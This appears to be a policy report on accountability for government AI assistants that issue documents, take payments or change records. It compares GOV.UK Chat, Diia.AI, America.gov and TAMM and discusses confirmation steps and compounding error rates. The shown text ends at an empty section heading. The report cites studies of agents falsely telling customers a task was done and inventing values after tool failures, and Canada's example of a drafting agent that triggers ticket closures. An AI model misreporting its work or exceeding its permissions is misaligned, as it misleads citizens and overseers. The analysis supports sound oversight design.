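# Accountability for government AI assistants that complete transactions

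## What government AI assistants do now, and what accountability means

A government AI assistant is a conversational system, running on a language model, that a public body offers to the public. Most answer questions, but a few have begun to complete transactions by issuing a document to an identified person, moving money or changing an official record. Somebody has to be accountable for errors in either case, but the more of the work an assistant does, the fewer chances the person using it has to catch a mistake before it takes effect.

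Government AI assistants now in use range from tools that answer questions to tools that complete transactions. Britain's GOV.UK Chat, which reached the public in spring 2026, answers questions from the government's published guidance. Ukraine's Diia.AI, which began work in September 2025, issues income and residency certificates and presents traffic fines for payment. DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's official transparency record for the British tool, states that the tool takes no actions on a user's behalf. Its "Appeals and review" section, where a department can explain how people contest an outcome, briefly states that the tool only summarises guidance and neither makes decisions nor assists them. That answer is enough for an assistant that only supplies information, but it would be a poor one for an assistant that issues a parent a certificate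 about a child, whether or not the country's law counts that as a decision.

### GOV.UK Chat and the British plans

The Government Digital Service (GDS), the unit inside DSIT that runs the GOV.UK website, released GOV.UK Chat to users of its mobile app on 26 March 2026 without publicity, and launched it officially on 14 May. By then, according to GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), more than 7,800 people had asked it more than 15,000 questions, most often about tax, driving and transport, and benefits. These people came across the tool unprompted, so the figures are a weak guide to eventual demand. DSIT's launch announcement, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, cites research suggesting that the tool could answer up to half of the questions that callers bring to government helplines.

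Government AI assistants rely mainly on two technologies. The first is the language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. It answers a question by generating a plausible continuation, one piece at a time. This process doesn't check sentences against a source, so the model can produce fluent statements that are false.

The usual remedy is retrieval, in which search software finds passages relevant to the question and gives them to the model before it writes an answer. DSIT's record describes in unusual detail how this works in GOV.UK Chat. GDS starts with more than 700,000 pages, removes document types that are likely to contain personal data or are unsuitable for a chatbot, and keeps about 100,000 pages. Software splits these into roughly 700,000 passages and converts each into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar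 numbers. It converts the user's question in the same way and selects the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. The model then receives the question, the passages and an instruction to ignore what it learned in training.

An instruction of that kind makes errors rarer without ruling them out. GDS therefore passes each draft answer through a further language-model check, attaches links to the pages behind it and reminds users to verify what they read. (DSIT published the record in October 2025, for a test with at most 2,000 users over four weeks, so the particulars belong to the pilot. The model at that stage was Claude Sonnet 4, from the American company Anthropic.)

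GOV.UK Chat can fit its answers to the facts a user types in, but it does not draw on official records about that person. Users can describe their situation in general terms, and Which?'s *Government launches AI chatbot* notes that the tool accepts a salary figure. Pattern-matching software rejects questions that contain a phone number, an email address or a card number. Which? also reports 90% accuracy in final testing.

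GDS has said it wants to go further. In a blog post written before the launch, under the heading "From answers to actions", it said it was exploring three options: simple transactions through the chat, which it said were inspired by Diia.AI; handing users over to a department's customer support; and placing GOV.UK Chat inside services built by departments. In the same post, GDS raised the possibility of passing a user from GOV.UK Chat to a department's own AI agent, in which case two public bodies would share a single conversation.

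None of this had become a live transaction by the summer. On 1 July, Cummings (2026) wrote in *GOV.UK app* that GDS was still exploring how AI agents could help people complete tasks. Cummings, the director responsible for GOV.UK products, also announced a test that would let app users see their own driver and vehicle records. The test doesn't involve the chat assistant, but it puts personal records in the same app.

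In a separate British project, DSIT chose Anthropic to help build and pilot a GOV.UK assistant for people looking for work. The assistant gives tailored career advice, helps people find training and routes them to suitable services. It keeps context between visits, and users can control what it remembers or opt out. Anthropic calls the system "agentic", the industry's word for software that pursues a task through several steps, but the service it describes does less than the word suggests. The functions in its announcement are advice, explanation and routing, and none of them files a claim or changes a record.

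### Diia.AI

Diia is the Ukrainian state's portal and mobile app for documents and public services. The Ministry of Digital Transformation put an assistant on the portal in September 2025, and the income certificate became the first service that a person could complete entirely in the chat. The assistant became available in the app in May 2026. The ministry's *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026) lists three services there: a residency certificate for an adult, one for a child, and the payment of traffic fines. The assistant runs on Google's Gemini model.

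Retrieval alone cannot issue a certificate, so assistants that complete transactions generally use a third technology, the tool call. Developers give the model a list of functions it may request, each with a name and the details it requires. One function might issue a residency certificate and require the identifier of the person it concerns. When a conversation calls for that function, the model produces a short structured request instead of prose. Ordinary software reads the request, applies any checks the developers have built in, and runs the function. The result returns to the model, which writes a reply. The model never accesses the official register directly, but other software treats its request as an instruction. A wrong detail in the request can therefore lead to a certificate for the wrong child, rather than just a misleading sentence, as in GOV.UK Chat.

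Press accounts of Diia.AI describe some of what the user sees. An adult who wants a residency certificate only has to type the request to start the process. 24tv.ua's *ДіяAI меняет формат общения с государством* reports that the chat then shows whether the document is in progress or ready, and offers it for download. Some operations, such as producing legally significant documents, may also require the app's electronic signature. Dovhaniuk's *“Diia” launched its own AI agent in the application* says that a parent requesting the certificate for children ticks which of them it should cover. For fines, the assistant starts the exchange by sending a notice with the date, the amount, the violation and a payment link. After the person pays, a receipt arrives in the chat.

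Since July 2026 people have also been able to order the income certificate on the portal by speaking. InternetUA's *Голосовий помічник у Дія.AI* (2026) adds that voice works only after the user turns it on in the profile settings, and that the system keeps the whole exchange as text. The user can return to that text if a spoken request goes wrong.

It is hard to establish how many people use Diia.AI for transactions rather than questions. In March 2026, when the assistant ran only on the portal, RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically* reported more than 200,000 users and more than 6,000 certificates. On those figures, at most about 3% of users had obtained a certificate. The rest were presumably asking about the 150 or more services the assistant gives guidance on.

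The app brought a far larger audience. EconoTimes' *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month* (2026) reported in November that the ministry had counted 3 million citizens using the agent there in its first month. About 350,000 had written to the portal assistant by June. These user counts don't show how many certificates or payments went through. The number of completed transactions matters more for accountability, because each one could result in a wrong document or a wrong payment.

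These services are modest. A residency certificate reports what is already in a register without changing it. Paying a fine moves money, but the person makes the payment. In May, the ministry described the agent as still learning and in open beta, a public test, though the certificates and payments are real. The ministry wants AI agents to do much more. Danylo Tsvok, its chief AI officer, told RBC-Ukraine that they would eventually handle the entire interaction between citizens and government agencies. Someone who writes "I've had a baby" would immediately receive the necessary steps and an offer to apply for the state's package for newborns.

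### America.gov and Abu Dhabi's TAMM

The United States launched America.gov, a chatbot from the federal government's design office, the National Design Studio, on 29 September 2026. *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* (Scribner, 2026) quotes the site's claim that it turns "29,000 websites into one". The chatbot uses Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. At launch, it answered questions and directed people to the right federal site, according to FedScoop's *Trump launches AI-fueled America.gov in bid to tie government services together*.

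Officials gave different dates for when the platform would do more. MeriTalk's *Trump Launches AI-Powered America.gov Platform* reported that the White House, in its fact sheet, promised passport renewal and Medicare enrolment before the end of 2026. Joe Gebbia, the government's chief design officer, spoke of users completing a process on the platform in 2027. An executive order signed on launch day directs agencies to connect their services, and the White House budget office has until late December to tell them how. In early November, FedScoop's *Next up for America.gov?* still described the site as mainly directing users elsewhere.

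One application has since arrived. Dille (2026), in *State Department to pilot online passport applications for first-time applicants*, described the new passport pilot as accessible through America.gov, "the federal government's AI-powered chatbot", which might suggest that the chatbot takes the application. The official notice points to something more conventional. As Uno TV's *¿Te naturalizaste estadounidense?* sets out its contents, the pilot opened on 16 November to naturalised adults seeking a first passport and to some former passport holders. The applicant:

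- answers eligibility questions on America.gov;
- proves their identity through Login.gov, the federal sign-in service;
- returns to America.gov to check and correct the details and fill in what is missing;
- uploads a photograph and records the oath on video.

A passport officer then reviews the application under the same procedures as a paper form. These are the steps of a good web form, and none of them requires a language model. The assistant and the transaction are available at the same web address, which so far seems to be their only connection.

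Abu Dhabi's assistant goes furthest, at least by its government's account. People already use TAMM, the emirate's single app for public services, to make payments and submit applications. In October 2025 the government presented an addition called AutoGov, which it described as an AI public servant that handles recurring tasks such as licence renewals and bill payments once a user has set preferences. A launch announcement is weaker evidence than a count of completed renewals, and it doesn't show how often the system still stops to ask the user.

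### Five rungs

These systems can be ranked by how much of a transaction the person still carries out. This is more useful than sorting them by labels like "agent" and "assistant", which their makers use freely.

| Rung | What the assistant does | What the person does | Examples, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. General information | Explains the rules, using only what the person types | Everything else | GOV.UK Chat; the America.gov chatbot; most use of Diia.AI |
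| 2. Personalised information | Draws on a record or a stored history of that person | Decides what to do and does it | The GOV.UK jobseeker pilot; Diia.AI's notices of fines |
| 3. Pre-filled form | Prepares an application or payment | Checks it, completes it and submits it | Diia.AI's payment links; the US passport pilot, though as a web form beside the chatbot |
| 4. Action after approval | Carries out the transaction | Approves this particular transaction | Diia.AI's certificates |
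| 5. Action without fresh approval | Carries out the transaction under an earlier, general permission | Learns of it afterwards | TAMM's AutoGov, as announced |

A single product can be on several rungs at once, and Diia.AI is on four. Anyone who says an assistant "acts" or "only informs" should therefore specify which service they mean.

Some of these classifications are debatable. Diia.AI's adult residency certificate is classed as an approved action because the person asks for that document by name, but they give no approval beyond the request itself. A confirmation step, meaning a screen or message on which the person approves the action before the system carries it out, would also show them how the software had interpreted the request. The tick-box for children is closer to a confirmation step. The line between personalised information and a pre-filled form is also unclear, since a notice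 of a fine with a payment link has elements of both.

The ladder measures how many chances a person has to notice an error before it takes effect, not how much harm the error can do. Someone who gives up a benefit claim after a wrong general answer may lose far more than someone who receives a faulty certificate and orders another. On the lower rungs, the person still has to read, decide and submit, and may notice the mistake at any of those steps. Once the assistant acts under a general permission, the person may first learn of a mistake from a charge on their bank statement.

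### What accountability means

Much writing on public accountability starts from the definition in Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor, an ombudsman or a professional body, and the consequences it can impose range from damages to public criticism.

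Every part of the definition is necessary. Publishing information, for instance, is not enough for accountability, because nobody in particular has to read it, ask about it or respond. The GOV.UK Chat record is a useful disclosure that lists a senior responsible owner, the suppliers and the risks, and a forum could use it as a starting point. But the record does not provide that forum, and according to its entry on appeals, there is nothing to appeal against.

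The first step in applying the definition to an assistant is to identify the actor. This has to be a named body rather than the software, which can generate text that looks like an explanation but has no conduct to justify and nothing to lose. For GOV.UK Chat, the actor is fairly easy to identify because GDS runs the tool, although Anthropic supplies the model and Amazon the computing.

Accountability is harder to assign for America.gov. In an interview reported by FedScoop, Mary Bati, the National Design Studio's chief information officer, stressed that the White House, the studio and the agency hosting the platform "don't own" the functions people will reach through it. On passports, Bati described the platform as a doorway to the State Department. That department does decide who gets a passport, but Bati's description leaves open who answers for a fault in the platform itself, such as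 a chatbot that turns away an eligible applicant, because the State Department does not run the chatbot. Bovens discusses this difficulty as the problem of "many hands", in which many people and offices contribute to a result and each can blame another.

For government assistants, accountability means that an identified body has a duty to explain what happened, and that whoever receives the explanation can judge it and impose consequences. The word is often also used for two related ideas, liability and redress. Liability is a legal duty to bear a loss or compensate for it. Redress is everything done to put things right for a person after an error, including correction, reversal, apology and compensation.

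Each of the three can occur without the others. Suppose an assistant issues a residency certificate for the wrong child and a parent misses a school enrolment deadline. The parent needs all three but may get only one. If a clerk sends the right certificate the same afternoon, the parent has part of the redress but no explanation. If a parliamentary committee questions the minister about the fault, it exercises accountability, but the child still has no school place. If the ministry pays the family under a settlement without admitting liability, the family has its money, but the public doesn't learn whether other parents received wrong certificates.

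What the actor has to explain also changes with the rung. For a general answer, the forum needs the question, the reply and the guidance as it stood that day. DSIT keeps questions and answers for 12 months, which makes such an inquiry possible during that period. For an approved action, the forum also needs to know what the person saw when approving it and what the software then did. Where an assistant acts on a standing permission, the duty has to start with telling the person that something has happened, because people cannot demand an explanation for a transaction they don't know about.

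## How a request in a chat becomes an official act

An assistant that completes transactions has to turn an ordinary sentence into an exact instruction to a government computer system. A change of address is a useful example because the request is short and common but can go wrong in many ways. The UK government suggested in *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home* (August 2025) that an AI agent could one day update the address on a person's digital driving licence, register them with a new doctor and put them on the right electoral roll. It said a national rollout could begin in late 2027 at the earliest. GOV.UK Chat can't do any of this yet, and Diia.AI completes some services but not address changes.

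Suppose a tenant signs in to a hypothetical government assistant that can update addresses, and proves who he is. He then types "I have moved, update my address." Six steps follow before the assistant replies that the government has his new address.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Understand the request | His sentence and the conversation so far | A goal: record a new home address for this person |
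| 2. Choose the service | The goal and a list of available services | One or more services, such as the address change for driving licences |
| 3. Collect the details | The list of details the service requires, and his answers | A completed request with the new address and the date of the move |
| 4. Obtain approval | The completed request, shown on a screen | His approval, correction or refusal |
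| 5. Call the government system | The approved request | A changed record and a response from the system |
| 6. Record and report the result | The system's response | A log entry and a message to the tenant |

The request becomes an official act when the government system changes the record in step 5. Before that, a mistake wastes only a little of the tenant's time, but once the record has changed, someone has to find the mistake and correct it.

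### From the sentence to the approval

The tenant's sentence leaves out the date of the move, whether his children moved with him, and which government records he has in mind. A language model tends to fill such gaps with a likely reading, which may be wrong. *FAMA* (2026), a study of agents that use software tools, gives the example of an agent that processes a return when the customer wanted an exchange. Pete Kowalczyk, a designer in GDS's AI Studio, found a similar weakness in the logs of a retrieval chatbot connected to GOV.UK. He reports in *'Active listening' for chat interfaces* that a system that answers straight away can misread what the person needs, and that it struggles with several requests at once. Asking a clarifying question is an easy remedy, although every extra question makes the chat more like the form it replaces.

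The model chooses a service from a catalogue of functions that its developers have given it. Lviv IT Cluster's *Diia.AI* (2025), an account of how the contractor Kitsoft built Diia.AI, reports that the system's catalogue follows the Model Context Protocol, a standard format that also sets out what result each service should return. GDS is testing a different kind of catalogue, a map of how government services relate to one another and when each applies.

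The GDS team has tried its agent on people who have moved house. Kowalczyk's *Using agentic AI to curate tasks for users* gives examples. For someone who wants to update their driving licence, the agent does that first and then offers related tasks. For someone who isn't sure what to do, it could first update their address across government. The invented tenant's request falls between these two cases. An assistant that changes only his licence may leave him believing that the tax office also has his new address, while one that changes everything may alter records he didn't mean to touch. Kowalczyk notes that some of the services in these experiments don't yet exist across government.

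Agents have often made mistakes when collecting the details for a request. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) examined 717 tasks in which an agent started with a plan of the highest quality. The agent still produced a wrong result in 235 of them, about a third. In nearly half of those failures, it picked the right action but supplied at least one wrong detail. Current models are much better, so the rate is out of date, but this type of error remains possible. For example, if the tenant lives at Flat 3, 41 Station Road, the request might contain only "41 Station Road".

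Automatic checks catch some of these errors. The *Agentic AI addendum* from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency recommends that agents produce structured outputs, which other software can validate. Such software will reject an address without a postcode, but it may well accept "41 Station Road" without a flat number, because the building exists.

A better defence is to take exact details out of the conversation. Newton-Dunn, in *Principles for using conversational and deterministic UI*, proposes that GDS use free conversation to find out what a person wants, and fixed elements such as buttons, checkboxes and text boxes to collect specific facts. The tenant would then pick his flat from a list. Diia.AI goes further with facts that the state already holds. According to Lviv IT Cluster, software removes names, addresses and document numbers before a request reaches the language model,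 and the Diia system adds the personal data afterwards. This is meant to protect privacy, but it also prevents the model from garbling those details. It helps less with a new address, which the tenant has to supply himself.

The tenant may also fail to correct a mistake he has seen. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) tests agents with simulated users who let an agent's wrong assumption stand. It describes one failure in which the agent goes ahead when the user has confirmed only one of several items. The tenant might confirm the street and never notice that the assistant has assumed he moved today.

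The confirmation step is the tenant's last chance to stop the change before it takes effect, so it has to show the exact request the software will send. A friendly summary written by the language model can mention "your new flat on Station Road" even when the request lacks the flat number. A good screen would show the old and new addresses next to each other, the date of the move and every register that will change. It can still fail if the tenant presses "confirm" without reading it.

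### From the approval to the reply

Ordinary software now sends the request to the register. Programmers often assume that such a call is atomic, meaning that it either succeeds or fails and that the response reliably shows which. Real systems break this assumption, and Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, describe four ways in which it happens:

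- The system makes the change, but the connection times out before the response arrives.
- The system makes the change, but a check immediately afterwards still finds the old address.
- Only part of the change goes through, perhaps the address without the date.
- Someone else has altered the record since the assistant last looked at it, and the two changes conflict.

Retrying a plain address change after a timeout does little harm, because the second attempt writes the same address again. But if the service also takes a fee and prints a new licence card, the tenant could pay twice and receive two cards. Mansoor and colleagues propose that software check the record first and retry only if the change is missing. The software has to check the whole result, including the date, because a new entry may exist but be incomplete. Each attempt also carries an idempotency key, a reference that lets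 the receiving system detect a repeat and ignore it. In 300 simulated runs, half with this method and half without, the method significantly reduced duplicate actions while completing about as many tasks.

The assistant then has to tell the tenant what happened, and it can report an action as done when the record hasn't changed. Advani (2026) calls this false success in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, a study of 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. The models came from eight families and included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which newer models have since replaced. The agents failed in 1,730 conversations, and in 616 of those, or about 6% of all conversations, the agent told the customer that it had done the job.

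False success made up 3% of failures in the telecom conversations, where the simulated customer could also check the state of things, compared with 45% to 48% in the airline and retail conversations, where only the agent could change the record. Advani treats the connection as a hypothesis, because telecom was the only setting where customers could check and it may have differed in other ways. Still, the result suggests a simple safeguard of linking the message "your address has been updated" to the record itself. The GDS test that will let app users see their own driver records could provide such a view for driving licences.

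Asking a second language model to read the conversation is a poor substitute. Advani tried five models, and none was much better than chance at telling false successes from real ones, apparently because they took confident closing words as evidence that the job was done. When a simple statistical classifier flagged 10% of conversations for human review, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best language model. Half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, so staff could use it to find suspicious cases but not to decide them.

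The government system's response is part of the problem. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents whose tools had failed made up a value, or a reason for not giving one, in 10% to 25% of cases. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the response clearly signalled a failure. Adding one sentence to the agent's instructions, naming a failure state it could report, cut the dishonest replies by a factor of about ten. A register that returns an empty field when it is out of service therefore makes an invented answer more likely, and a department can fix that without changing the language model.

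### When one change reaches other registers

False results can also spread to other records. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a flight-booking agent that announced success without looking at the page that would have shown whether the booking had gone through. The agent then created two real calendar entries with flight numbers, a reservation number and the status "confirmed". Anyone who opened the calendar later would have found what looked like independent evidence of a booking.

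The risk of error grows in the same way when one request changes several government records. Suppose that the tenant's assistant sends his new address to five registers, covering his licence, tax, benefits, doctor and vote. If each update independently succeeds 99% of the time, about 4.9% of such requests leave at least one register out of date. The tenant might get a general message that his address has changed, then discover months later that his polling card went to his old home.

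A wrong address that reaches all five registers is harder to find. Every update succeeds and the registers agree, so an official who compares a person's licence with their tax record will see a match. Correcting the register where the error began doesn't necessarily correct the other four. The assistant would have to keep a list of every register it updated and send the correction to each.

### How small error rates add up

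The figures in this example are assumptions, not measurements of a real assistant. Suppose that each of the six steps is right 99% of the time, and that an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another. The chance that all six go right is 0.99 to the sixth power, or about 94.1%, so about 5,850 of every 100,000 requests go wrong somewhere. If the confirmation step stops 60% of those, about 2,340 wrong transactions remain.

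That calculation overstates how many errors the confirmation step catches, because it assumes that the tenant can catch errors that haven't happened yet. He approves the request before the software calls the register and the assistant reports the result. If he can catch only errors from the first three steps, the confirmation step stops about 1,780 wrong requests instead of 3,510, and about 4,070 remain.

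The 60% also depends on people reading the screen, which they often don't do. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites studies in which people grew used to consent messages and accepted them by habit. It also cites an experiment in which a display helped people find an agent's errors faster but increased their false confidence. The table shows what happens if half or all of the users approve without reading and any who do read still catch 60%.

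| Who reads the confirmation screen | Wrong per 100,000 if it can reveal any error | Wrong per 100,000 if it can reveal only errors in steps 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2,340 | 4,070 |
| Half of users | 4,100 | 4,960 |
| Nobody | 5,850 | 5,850 |

Failures in real systems are unlikely to be independent. When they are correlated, fewer requests go wrong, but checks may miss more of the errors. Suppose every step fails on the same difficult 1% of requests. Then only 1,000 requests in 100,000 go wrong, far fewer than if the steps failed independently. An independent check that stops 60% of these errors would leave 400 wrong transactions, while a check that fails on the same requests would leave all 1,000.

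Correlation also weakens the case for adding more checks. In the original illustration, a second independent check that stops 60% of errors would cut the remaining 2,340 to about 940, but one that misses the same errors as the first would leave all 2,340. This could easily happen if a second language model reviewed the first model's summary of the request, since both would start from the same misunderstanding.

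*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) offers evidence that errors persist in this way. In 68 of the failed runs it examined (72%), the agent's own history contained evidence against the mistaken belief or action before the failure showed. Agents acted on that evidence in only seven of these runs, and in 19 others an agent acknowledged the problem but carried on. These were long tasks, in which a false belief could do more damage than in a single address change. Even so, a department shouldn't assume that later steps will correct a mistake made in the first.

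A shared cause also determines who is affected. If the address form mishandles flat numbers, the errors fall on people who live in flats, and trying again won't help them. The more popular the service, the more people are affected. Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation reported in *Our goal is to launch AI in the Diia app* (October 2025) that 20 services accounted for 70% of all requests in Diia. It expected the portal assistant to receive 300,000 requests a month. If all of those were transactions, the illustrative error rate of 2.3% would produce about 7,000 errors a month. At the same rate, about 140 of the roughly 6,000 certificates that Diia.AI had issued by March 2026 would be wrong.

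### The British design experiments

GDS has been designing ways to make people stop and look before an assistant acts. Its AI Studio has published a series of prototypes, which are mock-ups and test systems that don't carry out real transactions for the public. They grew out of interviews with carers, teachers, charity workers and others who act on people's behalf. Downs reports in *What human agency can teach us about designing agentic AI systems* that these helpers keep planning separate from doing. At a cancer care centre, for instance, the researchers saw staff deliberately delay action so that people had time to talk. Downs describes the findings as useful but not exhaustive.

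One prototype implements that separation as two chat screens. The first, titled "Clara's space", has a notice that conversations stay private and remain on the user's device. The second, titled "GOV.UK", has a warning that the government will receive the conversation. In the private space, the tenant could ask how a move might affect his benefits before telling any department that he has moved.

The next prototype, from Downs's *How might AI agents make work visible?*, shows the user the plan as a list of separate tasks, such as updating an address. The user can open a task to see what it requires, what its consequences are and why it is on the list. Another view separates tasks under way from those already done. Seeing the plan would help the tenant, whose request was ambiguous, because he could notice that it included his licence but not his tax record, and change it.

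Finally, the user commits with a deliberate gesture. In the design Downs describes in *How might AI agents create space for planning before action?*, a notice lists the information the user is about to share with GOV.UK, and the user swipes across the screen to start the plan. Until then, they can preview, pause or change it.

These are sensible ideas, and the visible plan is probably the most valuable, since it gives the tenant something specific to check. The case for the swipe is weaker. It prevents accidents because it takes more effort than a tap, but people can also swipe out of habit, and GDS hasn't published measurements of whether the gesture helps them notice errors. The private space also has a drawback, because if the misunderstanding began there, the government's logs won't contain the conversation that explains it.

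There is some evidence on how often an assistant should stop and ask. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) had 48 people supervise AI agents that made mistakes, and compared a single check at the end with checks at chosen points along the way. The intermediate checks cut the time to complete a task by about 14%, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. In earlier interviews, people also disliked the idea of checking every step, and one said they would rather do the job themselves. But the researchers chose the points to save time, and participants could correct and redo the work. A government assistant must ask before it changes the record, even if asking slows the task.

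GDS is also considering whether friction should vary with the situation. Kowalczyk's *Actions, skills and modes* describes a "careful compliance" mode with extra verification, which an agent might use when someone is planning for retirement. This is a better guard against habitual approval than requiring a swipe for every task, because people are more likely to read a warning if they rarely see one. An assistant should therefore save its most demanding confirmation for the transactions that could do the most damage.

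### Canada's guide to agentic AI

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2026, sets out when such checks are necessary. It is guidance rather than law, and it covers federal departments' use of AI systems that act as well as generate text. It is mainly about internal government work in which public servants make the final decisions, so it needs some adjustment before it fits an assistant that the public uses.

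The guide distinguishes four levels of autonomy, using the example of scheduling a meeting. An assistive system suggests times, and a person sends the invitations. A semi-autonomous system drafts the invitation for approval. With high autonomy, the system schedules the meeting on a general instruction and notifies the user. With adaptive autonomy, the highest level, it monitors people's availability, reschedules within set limits and refers exceptions to a person.

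In the tenant's case, an assistive system would explain how to change his address, and a semi-autonomous one would prepare the change and wait for his approval. A highly autonomous system would make the change as soon as he typed his request. An adaptive one might notice that he had redirected his post and update his address without being asked. At the two higher levels, the system might change his address before he could mention that he is only staying with his sister for a month.

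Two principles in the guide limit the damage. Bounded autonomy means that an agent has access only to the data, tools and permissions its task requires. By default it can read and draft, and it gets permission to make changes only for the step that needs it. Recoverability means that people can pause or stop the agent and return the system to a safe state. The agent must not be able to alter the log of its actions. Where an action cannot be fully undone, departments should offer previews, human approval and clear ways to correct the result, and lawyers should consider whether an agent is appropriate at all.

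The guide's most useful rule is that a department should build in a human review or confirmation before any action that changes state, such as sending a message, spending money or updating a record. The only exception is an action that is both "trivially reversible" and "demonstrably low" in expected impact. Under the guide, departments should also plan for fatigue among the people who do the checking, and find the resources for it.

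For a public assistant, the person who confirms will usually be the user. The tenant knows better than any official whether he lives in Flat 3, but he probably doesn't know whether a new address will trigger a review of his housing support. His confirmation is therefore a good test of the facts, but trained staff or software that reliably applies the rules need to check the consequences.

An illustrative case in the guide shows why a department needs both principles. A service agent drafts replies to clients and routes their requests to the right team. Its designers intended it only to draft. During a surge in demand, it starts triggering closures, because the ticketing system automatically marks requests as resolved after some reply and routing actions. Some clients get incomplete service, and employees have to reopen their requests.

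In the version that goes well, the agent has permission only to draft, and it pauses and alerts staff if it attempts anything that would close a ticket. Employees have a stop button and a tested way to reopen tickets. The agent still triggers closures when demand surges, and staff reopen the affected cases. The limits on its permissions evidently didn't hold completely, but the damage stayed small because someone had prepared a way to reopen tickets in advance. Reopening a ticket doesn't make up for the days a client lost, or bring back a client who saw "resolved" and gave up.

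### Which transactions an assistant could complete

The Canadian rule can be adapted to sort everyday transactions by how much harm an error would do and how completely someone could undo it. The type of service is a weaker guide, because a single type can contain both trivial and serious transactions. Dale's *Are service typologies the key to scaling agentic AI systems* reviewed 75 British government services and found eight types, including applications, registers, appointments and payments. An application, for example, might be for a parking permit or for the money a family lives on.

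The ratings below are judgements based on the Canadian rule, and a particular country's law could change them.

| Transaction | Consequence of an error | Reversibility | What an assistant could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue a residency certificate | Usually low | High: issue another | Complete it on request |
| Book or move an appointment | Low to moderate | High while other slots remain | Complete it after confirmation |
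| Change an address in one register | Moderate | High for the record, low for missed letters | Complete it after confirmation, then show the record |
| Pay a traffic fine | Moderate | Medium: a refund may take time | Prepare it; the person authorises the payment |
| Apply for child benefit | High | Medium: staff can amend it, but time may be lost | Prepare it; the person checks and submits |
| Withdraw a benefit claim | High | Low: earlier payments may not return | Explain the effects and pass the person to staff |

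Only the certificate, which leaves the register unchanged, comes close to meeting both of Canada's conditions for skipping a separate confirmation. It meets them less well if it names the wrong child and a parent has already given it to a school, because nobody can recall the information. This makes Diia.AI's tick-box for choosing children worth keeping.

In some places, paying a fine also ends the chance to contest it. The confirmation screen should state this where it applies. A benefit application includes statements by the applicant that can later lead to a demand for repayment, so the applicant should read them before submitting, even if the assistant has filled in every box correctly.

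An address change is harder to classify as reversible or irreversible. The tenant can correct the record in a minute, but by then a court letter may have gone to the wrong flat and a deadline may have passed. Correcting the record may not undo the legal effects of the mistake. If the change goes to five registers, undoing it may also involve five offices. An assistant should then treat the update as five transactions that share one set of details, and report the result of each.

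Departments can also make a transaction more reversible by redesigning it. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency describes a workflow in which an agent's actions can wait in a queue for approval. A department could use a similar queue to hold an address change for a day, notify the tenant at his existing phone number and email address, and let him cancel with one tap. He would lose very little by waiting and would have a second chance to notice the missing flat number before any letters went out. The same delay would be wrong for an emergency payment, because a day without money may do more harm than the error the delay prevents.

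## Identity, consent and the question of whose agent the assistant is

The tenant in the address example signed in before he asked for anything. Diia.AI users followed the same order at its launch, according to UNN's *AI assistant launched on Diia portal in Ukraine*. They opened the assistant, logged in to the portal and then typed a request. A login therefore shows that someone with the account holder's credentials, probably the account holder, was present before the transaction began. It can't show that the tenant understood the address change or wanted it, because nobody had mentioned an address yet.

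### What a login proves

A login is a form of authentication, but people can easily mistake it for authorisation, consent or a signature. The table shows how the four differ, using the example of a mother who wants an official document.

| Term | What it establishes | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Who is present | She logs in to the portal | Whether she may do what she asks |
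| Authorisation | That she may do it | The system lets her order a certificate for her own child, but not for a neighbour's | Whether she wants to |
| Consent | That she agrees to this act | She ticks one of her two children and orders the certificate | Whether anyone can later prove what she agreed to |
| Signature | That she approved this exact text | She signs an application electronically | Whether the text is true, and whether she understood it |

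Diia offers some of these as separate products. With Antibot, a company's customer confirms a request in the Diia app, and the company learns within seconds that the customer is a real person. The company collects no personal data, so the check doesn't identify the customer and proves even less than an ordinary login. Diia.Signature is a remote qualified electronic signature, which other organisations connect to under a separate agreement with Diia (2025). Both Ukrainian and EU law give a qualified signature the same force as a handwritten one. A user may experience both products as "confirming something in Diia", although Antibot only keeps out bots and Diia.Signature can bind the user to a contract.

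A user's age is one reason authorisation needs its own check. The Ukrainian government has amended the portal's rules so that people with a taxpayer number can identify themselves in the app from the age of 14, according to UNN's *Identification from 14 years old and AI technologies*. A 14-year-old can then log in as easily as an adult, but can't legally do everything an adult can. The Ministry of Digital Transformation's *Від ШІ-асистентів до ШІ-агентів* (2026), a set of recommendations on AI assistants and agents published in April, advises organisations to treat a user's age as a separate risk factor. Age would then affect how much an AI system may do without asking and which functions it offers.

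Consent is harder to establish because people give it at different levels of detail. Users must agree to terms and conditions before using GOV.UK Chat, but if GDS later adds transactions, that general agreement won't show that a user wanted a particular one. In the discussion paper *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), the four British regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) say they want businesses to help people fully understand what they have consented to or delegated. They also warn that users may find it hard to follow an agent that compares offers, accepts terms and pays almost at once. The paper is about consumer markets and isn't regulatory policy, but a citizen could lose track of a chain of government transactions in the same way.

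### Speaking for the state and writing for the citizen

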